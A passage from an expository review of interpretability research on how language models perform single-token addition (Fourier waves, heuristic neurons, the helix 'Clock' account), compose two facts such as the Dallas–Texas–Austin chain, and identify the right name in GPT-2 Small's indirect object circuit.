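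This correlation is weak evidence against an additive solution. A head with large outputs will cross both thresholds more often, whatever its function. A head could also use information from the subject to promote new answers and information from the earlier answers to suppress repeats, and add the two effects. Settling the question would require measuring the interaction term between the two sources of information.

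## Arithmetic in language models

To complete "36 + 59 =", a language model has to produce a number that depends on both numbers in the prompt. It could compute some properties of the answer separately, such as its approximate size and its last digit. If one set of components raises the logits of all numbers near 92 and another raises those of all numbers ending in 5, their combined effect is largest for 95. Alternatively, a later component could take both results as input and raise only the logit of 95. This step would be a conjunction rather than a sum, because the component would need both results together.

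Most detailed studies use only numbers that the model represents as a single token, so the model must produce the whole answer at once, without writing it digit by digit or working through intermediate steps in text.

### Magnitude and remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.74% of new problems correctly. They calculated each attention and MLP layer's contribution to the logits of the possible answers, and broke these contributions down into waves of different periods. A wave with a period of 2, for example, can raise the logits of all even numbers and lower those of all odd numbers.

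On a prompt for the sum of 15 and 93, the MLP in layer 33 gave more weight to even numbers, including the answer, 108. The attention output of layer 40 had its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10. Most MLP layers also gave more weight to numbers close to 108. The sum of the five largest waves in the final logits was enough to rank 108 first.

A simplified calculation for 36 + 59 shows why the model benefits from both long and short waves. Each wave has a height of 1 and peaks at 95.

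| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 or 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 or 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The three short waves give 95 the same score as every other number ending in 5. The long wave gives higher scores to numbers of about the right size, but it puts 95 only 0.002 ahead of its neighbours. Together, the four waves give 95 a lead of 0.19, and the strongest wrong answers are 85 and 105.

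Models' actual errors follow this pattern. Zhou and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, four solved examples in the prompt. The error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 needed no examples, and all their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. The team could not inspect the internals of these two OpenAI models. Their errors are weak evidence about the mechanism, because forgetting to carry a 1 in column addition also gives an answer that is off by 10.

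Zhou and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL depended on these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. They set the boundary between long and short periods at about 10.

| Waves removed | Accuracy, removed from attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without attention's short waves, its errors were smaller than 6. The team concluded that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders.

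The roles of attention and the MLPs are less distinct for the short waves. Removing these waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by under 2 percentage points if attention keeps its own, but by a further 51 points if attention has lost them too. The MLPs therefore also supply remainders, which partly duplicate those from attention. These accuracies include indirect effects, so they do not measure how much each layer contributed directly to the logits.

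The waves add up in the logits, but each wave already depends on both numbers. As in networks trained specifically for modular addition, adding separate effects of 15 and 93 cannot produce the remainder of their sum. When its attention pattern is held fixed, an attention layer only adds up information from different positions. An attention layer that promotes the right remainder must therefore use a pattern that depends on the numbers, or take input in which an earlier layer has already combined them.

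This mixture of size and remainders also depends on how the model learned to represent numbers. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from scratch reached 94.44% accuracy without noticeable short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small trained from scratch reached only 53.95%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained number embeddings, which already contained waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

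*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether such periodic structure emerges. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimiser. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch had single-token answers, so the absence of short waves in those models fits this result. A model doesn't have to solve addition by combining size with remainders, even if many pretrained models do.

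### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the partial answers in single neurons. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning them. The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300, as in "226 - 68 =".

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards then produced the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough to preserve most of the right answer's logit when the team replaced the other neurons' outputs with their averages. The team scored the reduced model by dividing the right answer's logit by the largest logit, so it could score well even if a wrong answer had a slightly higher logit.

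One of the important neurons, in layer 24, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On the example prompt, it raises the logit of the answer, 158, along with those of the 30 other numbers in the range. If a second neuron raised the logits of all numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the logits of those with 5 as their tens digit, only 158 would be raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

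The identified rules cover ranges, remainders such as "the result is divisible by 8", and patterns of digits. Some neurons respond to two equal numbers and raise the logit of 0 in subtraction. In division, some neurons promote a small set of otherwise unrelated results.

To classify a neuron, the team compared it with each candidate rule. If a rule covered 1,000 prompts, they took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active and checked how many of them the rule covered. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match. If the rule concerned the result, they first multiplied the neuron's activity by its effect on the right answer's logit. With this method, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

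The 60% threshold is easier to reach with broad rules than with narrow ones. A rule that the first number lies between 0 and 100 covers about a third of the prompts, so even a neuron with a random pattern would overlap with it by about a third. The team also compared each neuron with many candidate ranges and remainders. They chose the threshold by weighing false positives against false negatives, which they estimated by hand.

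### Removing the heuristic neurons

A match describes when a neuron is active but doesn't show that the model depends on it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed all the neurons that matched one rule and tested the model on problems that the rule covered. Accuracy on these problems started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that support the same answer, and partly to neurons that don't respond to every problem their rule covers.

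They then chose the neurons separately for each problem. For "226 - 68 =", these would include neurons for an even first number and for results between 150 and 180. Removing the best-matching neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that matched other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the final model and at earlier points in its training.

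These experiments show that the team could predict which neurons a problem depends on. They don't show that all of those neurons contribute independently to the logits, because ablation measures total effects. Many of the neurons are what Nikankin and colleagues call indirect heuristics, which respond to only one of the two numbers and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting plausible answers. Only the direct heuristics, which respond to both numbers and promote plausible answers, could be parts of an additive solution.

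The model's mistakes are weakly consistent with the idea that it adds up the support each neuron gives an answer. In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved and 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The team concluded that the rules were present but did not promote the answer strongly enough. A better test would compare the support for the right answer with the support for the strongest wrong answer.

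### The helix of the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate the residual stream at a number $a$ with a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

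The cosines and sines place the number on circles, and $a$ moves it along a line. A path that goes round a circle while moving along a line is a helix, so this combination is called a generalised helix.

They tested it with activation patching. They gave the model prompts with the wrong first number and, at that number's position, replaced the residual stream with an approximation of the one for the right number. The table shows how much each replacement raised the right answer's logit in GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where that replacement worked best.

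| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The actual residual stream | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 |

The helix restored 86% of the full effect, although it replaced a 4,096-entry vector with a function of nine values. Leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, restored less. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the order of the numbers matters. The score is one answer's logit, not the difference between two answers' logits, so a replacement that raised every logit could also raise the score.

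Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add using the "Clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues first described in networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these copies to build the helix of $a+b$, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

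The change at layer 19 appears in several measurements. Most of the effect of the earlier MLPs passes through later components, and the helix of $a+b$ describes their outputs better with each layer. The later MLPs have more direct effect on the logits. Earlier neurons respond mainly to $a$ and $b$ separately, while later ones respond to $a+b$. GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems with only 1% of its neurons kept and the rest replaced with their averages. Replacing the inputs of the kept neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of that performance.

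The sum of $a$ and $b$ is therefore in the residual stream before most of the direct contributions to the logits. The researchers suspect that the MLPs compute it by multiplying cosines and sines, but they could not isolate that step.

The attention heads that directly raised the answer's logit also depended on the combined result from earlier MLPs. Five of the 20 most important heads attended to the last token, read that result and wrote it to the logits. Attention in Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2 XL may have promoted the correct remainders in the same way.

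It is less clear whether the last stage is additive. If each late neuron took input from only one circle, the model would add up scores for the different periods, as in the calculation for 95. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula allows a neuron's input to include all four periods. A neuron with a threshold could then activate only when several periods support the same answer, which would combine the partial answers before they reach the logits.

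### Where the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one algorithm that models carry out in stages. Their observations are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle of $a+b$ will be most active for results with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues' method could classify it as a remainder heuristic. The method could classify a neuron that reads the period-100 circle as a range heuristic.

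The disagreement is about what comes before these neurons. If the heuristics are independent, damaging one should leave the others intact, but if they all take the same helix as input, damaging the helix should weaken them together. The patching results in GPT-J favour a shared helix, but Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons and did not test whether they had a common input.

The two teams also focused on different models. Nikankin and colleagues' main results come from Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix of $a+b$ had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in their other two models, and they suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model uses together. The tests differed in difficulty even for the same model. GPT-J solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions, which used numbers up to 99 and extra instructions in the prompt, but 23% of Nikankin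 and colleagues', which went up to 300 and had no instructions.

The helix also seems incomplete. On three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, leading principal components restored the answer better than the helix did. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, Ameisen and colleagues found important features that waves do not describe, for numbers starting with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. They still regard most of their addition features as precise or approximate versions of the Clock calculation, and they also found heuristics like those of Nikankin and colleagues.

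### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They used the same method as for the acronym "DAG" and identified features by checking which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated them. The table shows simplified versions of two paths they found. A third path carries more precise information about size.

| Step | Size | Last digit |
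|---|---|---|
| Read the two numbers | About 30, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combine them | A pair of approximate sizes | A 6 and a 9 |
| Describe the result | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |
| Bring both together | Ends in 95 | Ends in 95 |

The two paths meet in a late feature for sums ending in 95. To test this, the team reversed the sign of earlier features' activity. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the 95 feature, but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size suppressed the size path and the 95 feature but did not affect the rest of the last-digit path.

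This result alone doesn't establish a conjunction, because a plain sum of the two paths would also fall if either path failed. The problems that activate the feature are stronger evidence. A feature for sums ending in 95 is inactive for a sum of 85, which has the right last digit, and for a sum of 92, which is about the right size. With its activity written as 1 or 0, the interaction term is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, the same as for AND. The feature can produce this conjunction in one step because it adds its inputs and then applies a threshold.

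There is an earlier conjunction in the last-digit path, where one feature detects a 6 together with a 9. Ameisen and colleagues call such features lookup tables, and explain why a model needs them. Let $f(a,b)$ be the input to a feature before its threshold. If the two numbers contribute separately, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each digit, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two inputs must be positive, so at least one of the other two must be positive as well, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. One step is therefore not enough to detect a sum of 5 in general. Features for particular pairs of digits solve the problem, since a later feature for "ends in 5" can add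 the signals from 6 and 9, 7 and 8, and so on.

The same limit applies to the neurons of GPT-J and Pythia, each of which takes a single weighted sum as input. Neurons in Llama 3 multiply two such sums, after applying a non-linear function to one of them, so they can detect some combinations in a single step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this difference explains why the helix of $a+b$ mattered less in Llama.

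Claude 3.5 Haiku also has an additive route to the answer. The feature for a 6 and a 9 directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, and the features for approximate size directly raise the logits of numbers in the right range. If each path added 2 to the logits of matching numbers, and the size path covered 88 to 97, then the logit of 95 would rise by 4 and every other logit by at most 2. The direct contributions could therefore select 95 without the late feature, if they were strong enough.

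The team's experiments do not show how much the model relies on each route. Reversing the 95 feature spread the model's predictions over a wide range of answers, while reversing the feature for a 6 and a 9 spread them over a range of about 5. But a reversed feature works against 95, so reversing it has a larger effect than removing it would. Setting the feature to zero while keeping both paths intact would better test whether the direct contributions are enough.

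Some interventions had less predictable results. When the feature for a number ending in 6 was reversed, the model confidently answered 98. This answer has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

These results also depend on a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku imperfectly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a wider set of tasks and reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. It treats the resulting diagrams as hypotheses to test by intervening in the original model. For 36 + 59, the interventions support two paths that later meet, but one problem cannot show how the model balances them in general.

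### Newer models

The models behind these accounts are all old now: GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J (2021), Pythia (2023), and the Llama 3 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku (both 2024). Much of the work from 2026 still uses the Llama 3 family. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts, which suggests that the mechanism is not limited to written sums. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) examines how Llama 3 writes the result at the last token, after attention has moved the numbers there. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) includes two small Llama 3.2 models and examines whether models use the same heuristic neurons for problems written as symbols, text and code.

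Models that split numbers into tokens differently may need different circuits. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit, so it has to combine the digits before it can represent the whole number. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to need additional algorithms, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their own conclusions might not hold for these models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

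## Questions that need two facts in sequence

To complete "The largest church in the world is located in the city of", a person would first identify the church and then recall where it stands. Chughtai and colleagues noted that a language model may be able to do this in a single forward pass (one run through its layers, which produces one token). They suggested that additivity might explain how, but left the question for future work.

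A model could complete the prompt "The largest church in the world is in the city of" with "Rome" in two ways. If it works additively, each phrase in the prompt raises the logits of the cities linked to it. "Church" might favour Rome, Paris and Barcelona, "largest in the world" might favour Rome and Tokyo, and "the city of" would favour cities in general. Rome gets the most support, although no component has identified St Peter's Basilica. If the model works sequentially, it first identifies the basilica and then looks up its city. This is composition, because the second lookup needs the result of the first. The basilica is called the bridge entity because it connects the two facts.

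### When a sum is enough

A model can correctly complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by summing contributions from separate words, without using the intermediate answer, Texas. Suppose "Dallas" adds 2 to the logits of Austin, Houston and Texas, and "capital" adds 2 to the logit of every capital, including Austin. Austin gets 4 and everything else gets at most 2. The same scheme works for Oakland and Sacramento, or for any other city whose name raises the logit of its own state's capital. A model's correct answers therefore can't show whether it adds or composes.

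A network cannot answer some other two-step questions with a plain sum. If Anna's mother comes from Oslo and her father from Rome, while Benoît's mother comes from Rome and his father from Oslo, the right answers follow the same XOR pattern as those for the pair's countries of birth and work.

Adding also takes more links than composing. With 1,000 cities, 50 states and ten facts about each state, a model that only adds needs 10,000 direct links from cities to answers. A model that composes needs 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 from states to facts. But it has to look the facts up in the right order, whereas contributions that are added can come from any layer in any order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if a model stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, it finds the bridge entity (here, the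 state) too late to use it. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time.

### The swap test

Replacing the intermediate fact inside the network can test whether a model retrieves two facts in sequence or links the question directly to the answer. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If it finds Texas and then looks up the capital, replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If it relies only on a link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should stay the same.

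A model could also do both. Suppose whichever state the model represents adds $s$ to the logit of its capital, "Dallas" adds $d$ directly to Austin's logit, and "capital" adds $q$ to the logit of every capital.

| Intervention | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| None | $d + s + q$ | $q$ |
| Texas off, California on | $d + q$ | $s + q$ |
| Texas at $-m$ times its normal strength, California at $k$ times | $d - ms + q$ | $ks + q$ |

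In a purely associative model, $s$ is zero and no swap changes the answer. With a swap at normal strength, Sacramento scores higher than Austin only if $s > d$. A stronger intervention requires only $(k+m)s > d$, so it can change the answer even if the direct link normally matters more. With $d = 3$, $s = 1$ and $q = 2$, Austin still scores higher after a swap at normal strength, by 5 to 3. With $k = m = 2$, Sacramento scores higher, by 4 to 3. A successful swap therefore shows that the intermediate fact affects the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

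### Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promoted features for producing the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then both promoted features for producing "Austin".

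The team tested this by inhibiting each group of features, reversing the sign of their activity as in the addition experiments. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but left the capital-naming features largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the capital-naming features made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. The method guarantees some of the effects among the features, because it holds activity before a chosen layer at the values the intervention sets. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

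The swap used California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". In tests with other replacements, the features for some places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly before the answer changed, which suggests that they fit less naturally into the circuit.

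The swap rules out direct association as the full explanation for this answer, but the graph also contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to a coherent feedforward loop, a pattern common in biological systems. In such a loop, one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, and both routes push in the same direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku composes two facts and also adds support from a direct association. Because the team suppressed the Texas features as well as adding the California ones, the result does not show which route contributes more in normal use.

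The model may find Texas by composition and then, in the second step, use it to find Austin by addition. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both connect directly to the logit of "Austin", as well as through the "Austin" features. If the Texas features raise the logits of Texan places and the capital-naming features raise those of capitals, Austin is the answer they share, as Italy was for the two components in the Colosseum example. The inhibition results fit this reading, since other capitals come first without the information about the state, and other words come first without the push towards capitals.

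The interaction term suggested that the feature for sums ending in 95 needs both inputs together. Measuring it for the "Austin" features could show whether they do too.

### The same task in Llama 3.1

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the same task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals. They worked with the model's own neurons instead of features from a replacement model, so their components had no approximation error. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the five highest logits and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total.

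For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The team picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", producing a capital, and producing "Austin". These match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, but Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and knew the earlier result, so the two findings are not fully independent. In *ADAG*, a 2026 follow-up, the same team notes that both circuits came from manual interpretation, and uses the capitals questions to test an automated method of grouping and describing components.

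The groups' names are also imprecise. The Dallas group contains two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one in layer 5 that responds to various places in Texas. The layer 5 neuron already carries much of the information that the Texas neurons need.

Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states, which is expected if Texas determines which capital gets support. Scaling can't replace the swap test, because it doesn't show whether substituting another state would make the model name that state's capital.

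The "state" neurons were the exception, possibly because the model retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas regardless of the question. Similarly, early layers gather facts about a landmark before the model has processed which fact is needed.

One neuron in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a consistent effect across the dataset. The team could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples by setting the neuron's activity to between zero and twice its normal value. They took this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The result also fits an additive second step, because with a weaker push towards capitals, the remaining support for words connected with Texas could put "Texas" itself first.

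### Recalling the bridge entity

One successful trace can't show how often models compose facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of composition in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. A typical prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity that links the two facts.

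The test of the first step, or hop, measured how strongly the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. It compared this with the score for a prompt that did not describe him, such as one about the singer of "Thriller". The score was higher with the right description in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. The test of the second hop pushed the residual stream towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases.

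Both hops succeeded in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. If the hops succeeded independently, their success rates of 0.7 and 0.6 would give 42%. On average, there is therefore no sign that a model that recalls the bridge entity more strongly is also more likely to use it. Results varied widely between prompt types, and in up to 23% of them both hops succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tests counted any increase, however small, and Yang and colleagues were looking for evidence that the route exists, even if other routes determine the answer.

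The first hop became more reliable in larger models, but the second did not. Balesni and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap. Even when a model had identified the bridge entity, it often did not use it in later layers. This would happen if the model identified the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact.

### Removing the shortcuts

The additive account predicts that two-step answers depend on direct associations. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove these associations from the test. Its example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because her name often appears near that phrase, or because the phrase often follows "the country of".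 Adding these two shortcuts gives much the same kind of solution as adding subject heads and relation heads.

The team started with about 100,000 questions and removed every one whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' training data, most of which was unavailable. This left 7,232 questions. The team also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer without the starting entity, and scored each model only on questions for which it knew both separate facts. The model had to answer without writing down the intermediate step. By these standards, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

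Among 41 models from nine families, the best answered over 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Direct association is unlikely to explain the success with countries. For a question about the national anthem of a university's country, the university and the anthem never appeared together in the collection, so the model had little opportunity to learn a link between them. It probably used the country in some form, although it could still have found the anthem by adding up support from the country and from "anthem".

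The result for countries comes from the 166 questions, out of 7,232, whose bridge is a country, and 123 of these ask for an anthem. The bridge is a year in 6,975 questions, so any average over the whole dataset would mostly reflect the models' failures with years.

Yang and colleagues also found that the models represented the bridge entity more often on the kinds of questions they answered well. Larger models were only slightly more accurate when they answered without written steps. Model size helped more when the models wrote out the steps, and accuracy then varied much less between types of bridge.

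This filter would have removed the Dallas question, because Dallas and Austin appear together in a great many documents. The most closely studied two-step circuit therefore comes from a question where a direct association was also available, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used both the association and the two-step path. Attribution graphs for questions with a country as the bridge would help show what a model does when no direct association exists.

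### Facts learned separately

A filter can miss documents, so Balesni and colleagues used invented facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 fictional couples and birthplaces. For example, a model might learn that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, to encourage the model to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

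All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without that step, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the team could measure, loss was about the same on the right answers as on randomly shuffled ones. A model that only added associations would behave this way, because "Russ" would support Hay and "city" would support every city in the data, but no city would get support from both.

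The team tried to put the facts in the right order by training the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance. In another attempt, they added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for its training questions, but not for new ones.

Accuracy rose above zero when both facts about a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as two-step reasoning, but it is a weak example because, by their own proposed explanation, training can link Russ directly to Showing when both appear in the same document, with Showing later. The models also succeeded when the prompt contained the target facts along with ten distracting chains. There they didn't need to retrieve anything from their weights, and attention could connect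 the two facts.

The clearest evidence of composition came from combining invented facts with real ones. The team taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts linking fictional people to real things. In one example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and the team asked the model who created her favourite language. No training document linked her to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model had to use Scala as an intermediate step.

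Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real fact about 65% of the time, and it answered the two-step question correctly about 20% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions correctly. It therefore used the two-step route on roughly a third of the questions where it could have.

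Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay comes from. These two representations may differ, so the first lookup may not produce what the second one needs. Chughtai and colleagues made a similar point about why a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Pretraining might have connected the two representations for Scala, but Balesni and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

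Small transformers can learn to chain two facts if trained for long enough. Wang and colleagues (2024), whose work Balesni and colleagues summarise, trained small models on artificial facts only three tokens long. After many passes through the data, the models developed a two-step circuit, another case of grokking. Whether the circuit formed depended on the ratio of two-step to single facts in the data, and it did not generalise to examples unlike those in training.

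In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that mixed the facts needed to answer a question with distracting ones. The model guessed at random among the candidate answers for a long time, then its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. Large language models given similar distractions also tended to guess at random. Both studies show that training can produce a sequential circuit, but under conditions very different from those in which large models learn facts.

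The large models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier. On questions about real entities, Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between scores with and without written steps may shrink as models grow. Larger models could be getting better at composing facts, or they could be storing more direct associations, which would also raise their scores.

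## Completing a sentence with the right name

In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small almost always gives the right name, "Mary", a higher logit than "John". It does this through a chain of dependent steps, but at the end several attention heads each add to the same name's logit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced both parts in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the gap averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

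### Detecting, suppressing and copying

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. The table leaves out ten of the heads, which are not part of these steps.

| Step | Heads | Layers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 duplicate-token heads, 4 induction heads and 2 previous-token heads | 0 to 6 | Record at the second "John" that the name occurred before, and where |
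| Suppress | 4 S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7 and 8 | Carry this record to the last word, "to" |
| Copy | 3 name mover heads | 9 and 10 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |

The S-inhibition heads receive the record through their values (V-composition) and pass it to the queries of the name movers (Q-composition). To test the second link, Wang and colleagues replaced only the signal it carries with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

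Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" disrupts the elimination, because both names now occur twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

The chain also contains a sum. The S-inhibition heads send two signals about the repeated name, one for the name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues inverted each signal so that it pointed to Mary instead of John, and measured the gap again.

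| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Inverted name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The interaction term is 3.55 + 0.99 − 1.77 − 3.16 = −0.39. This is small compared with the position signal's effect of 4.5 to 4.9, so the effects of the two signals are nearly additive. The signals still don't form an additive solution as defined earlier, because they change where later heads attend instead of contributing directly to the logits.

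### Three heads that copy the same name

The name movers do contribute directly. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

Each name mover raises the right answer, but they don't meet the condition that components differ in kind, because all three mainly raise "Mary" on the example sentence. If each increases Mary's lead over John by 1, one of them with three times the output would have the same effect as all three. In the Colosseum example, by contrast, no multiple of component A could separate Italy from Rome.

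A push towards names in general would be a different kind of effect, but comparing only two names leaves it out, as Chughtai and colleagues noted in their criticism of this work. The ablations could not reveal it either, because Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages over sentences from the same template with three different names. As they note, this removes information about which name to output but keeps the constant information that a name comes next.

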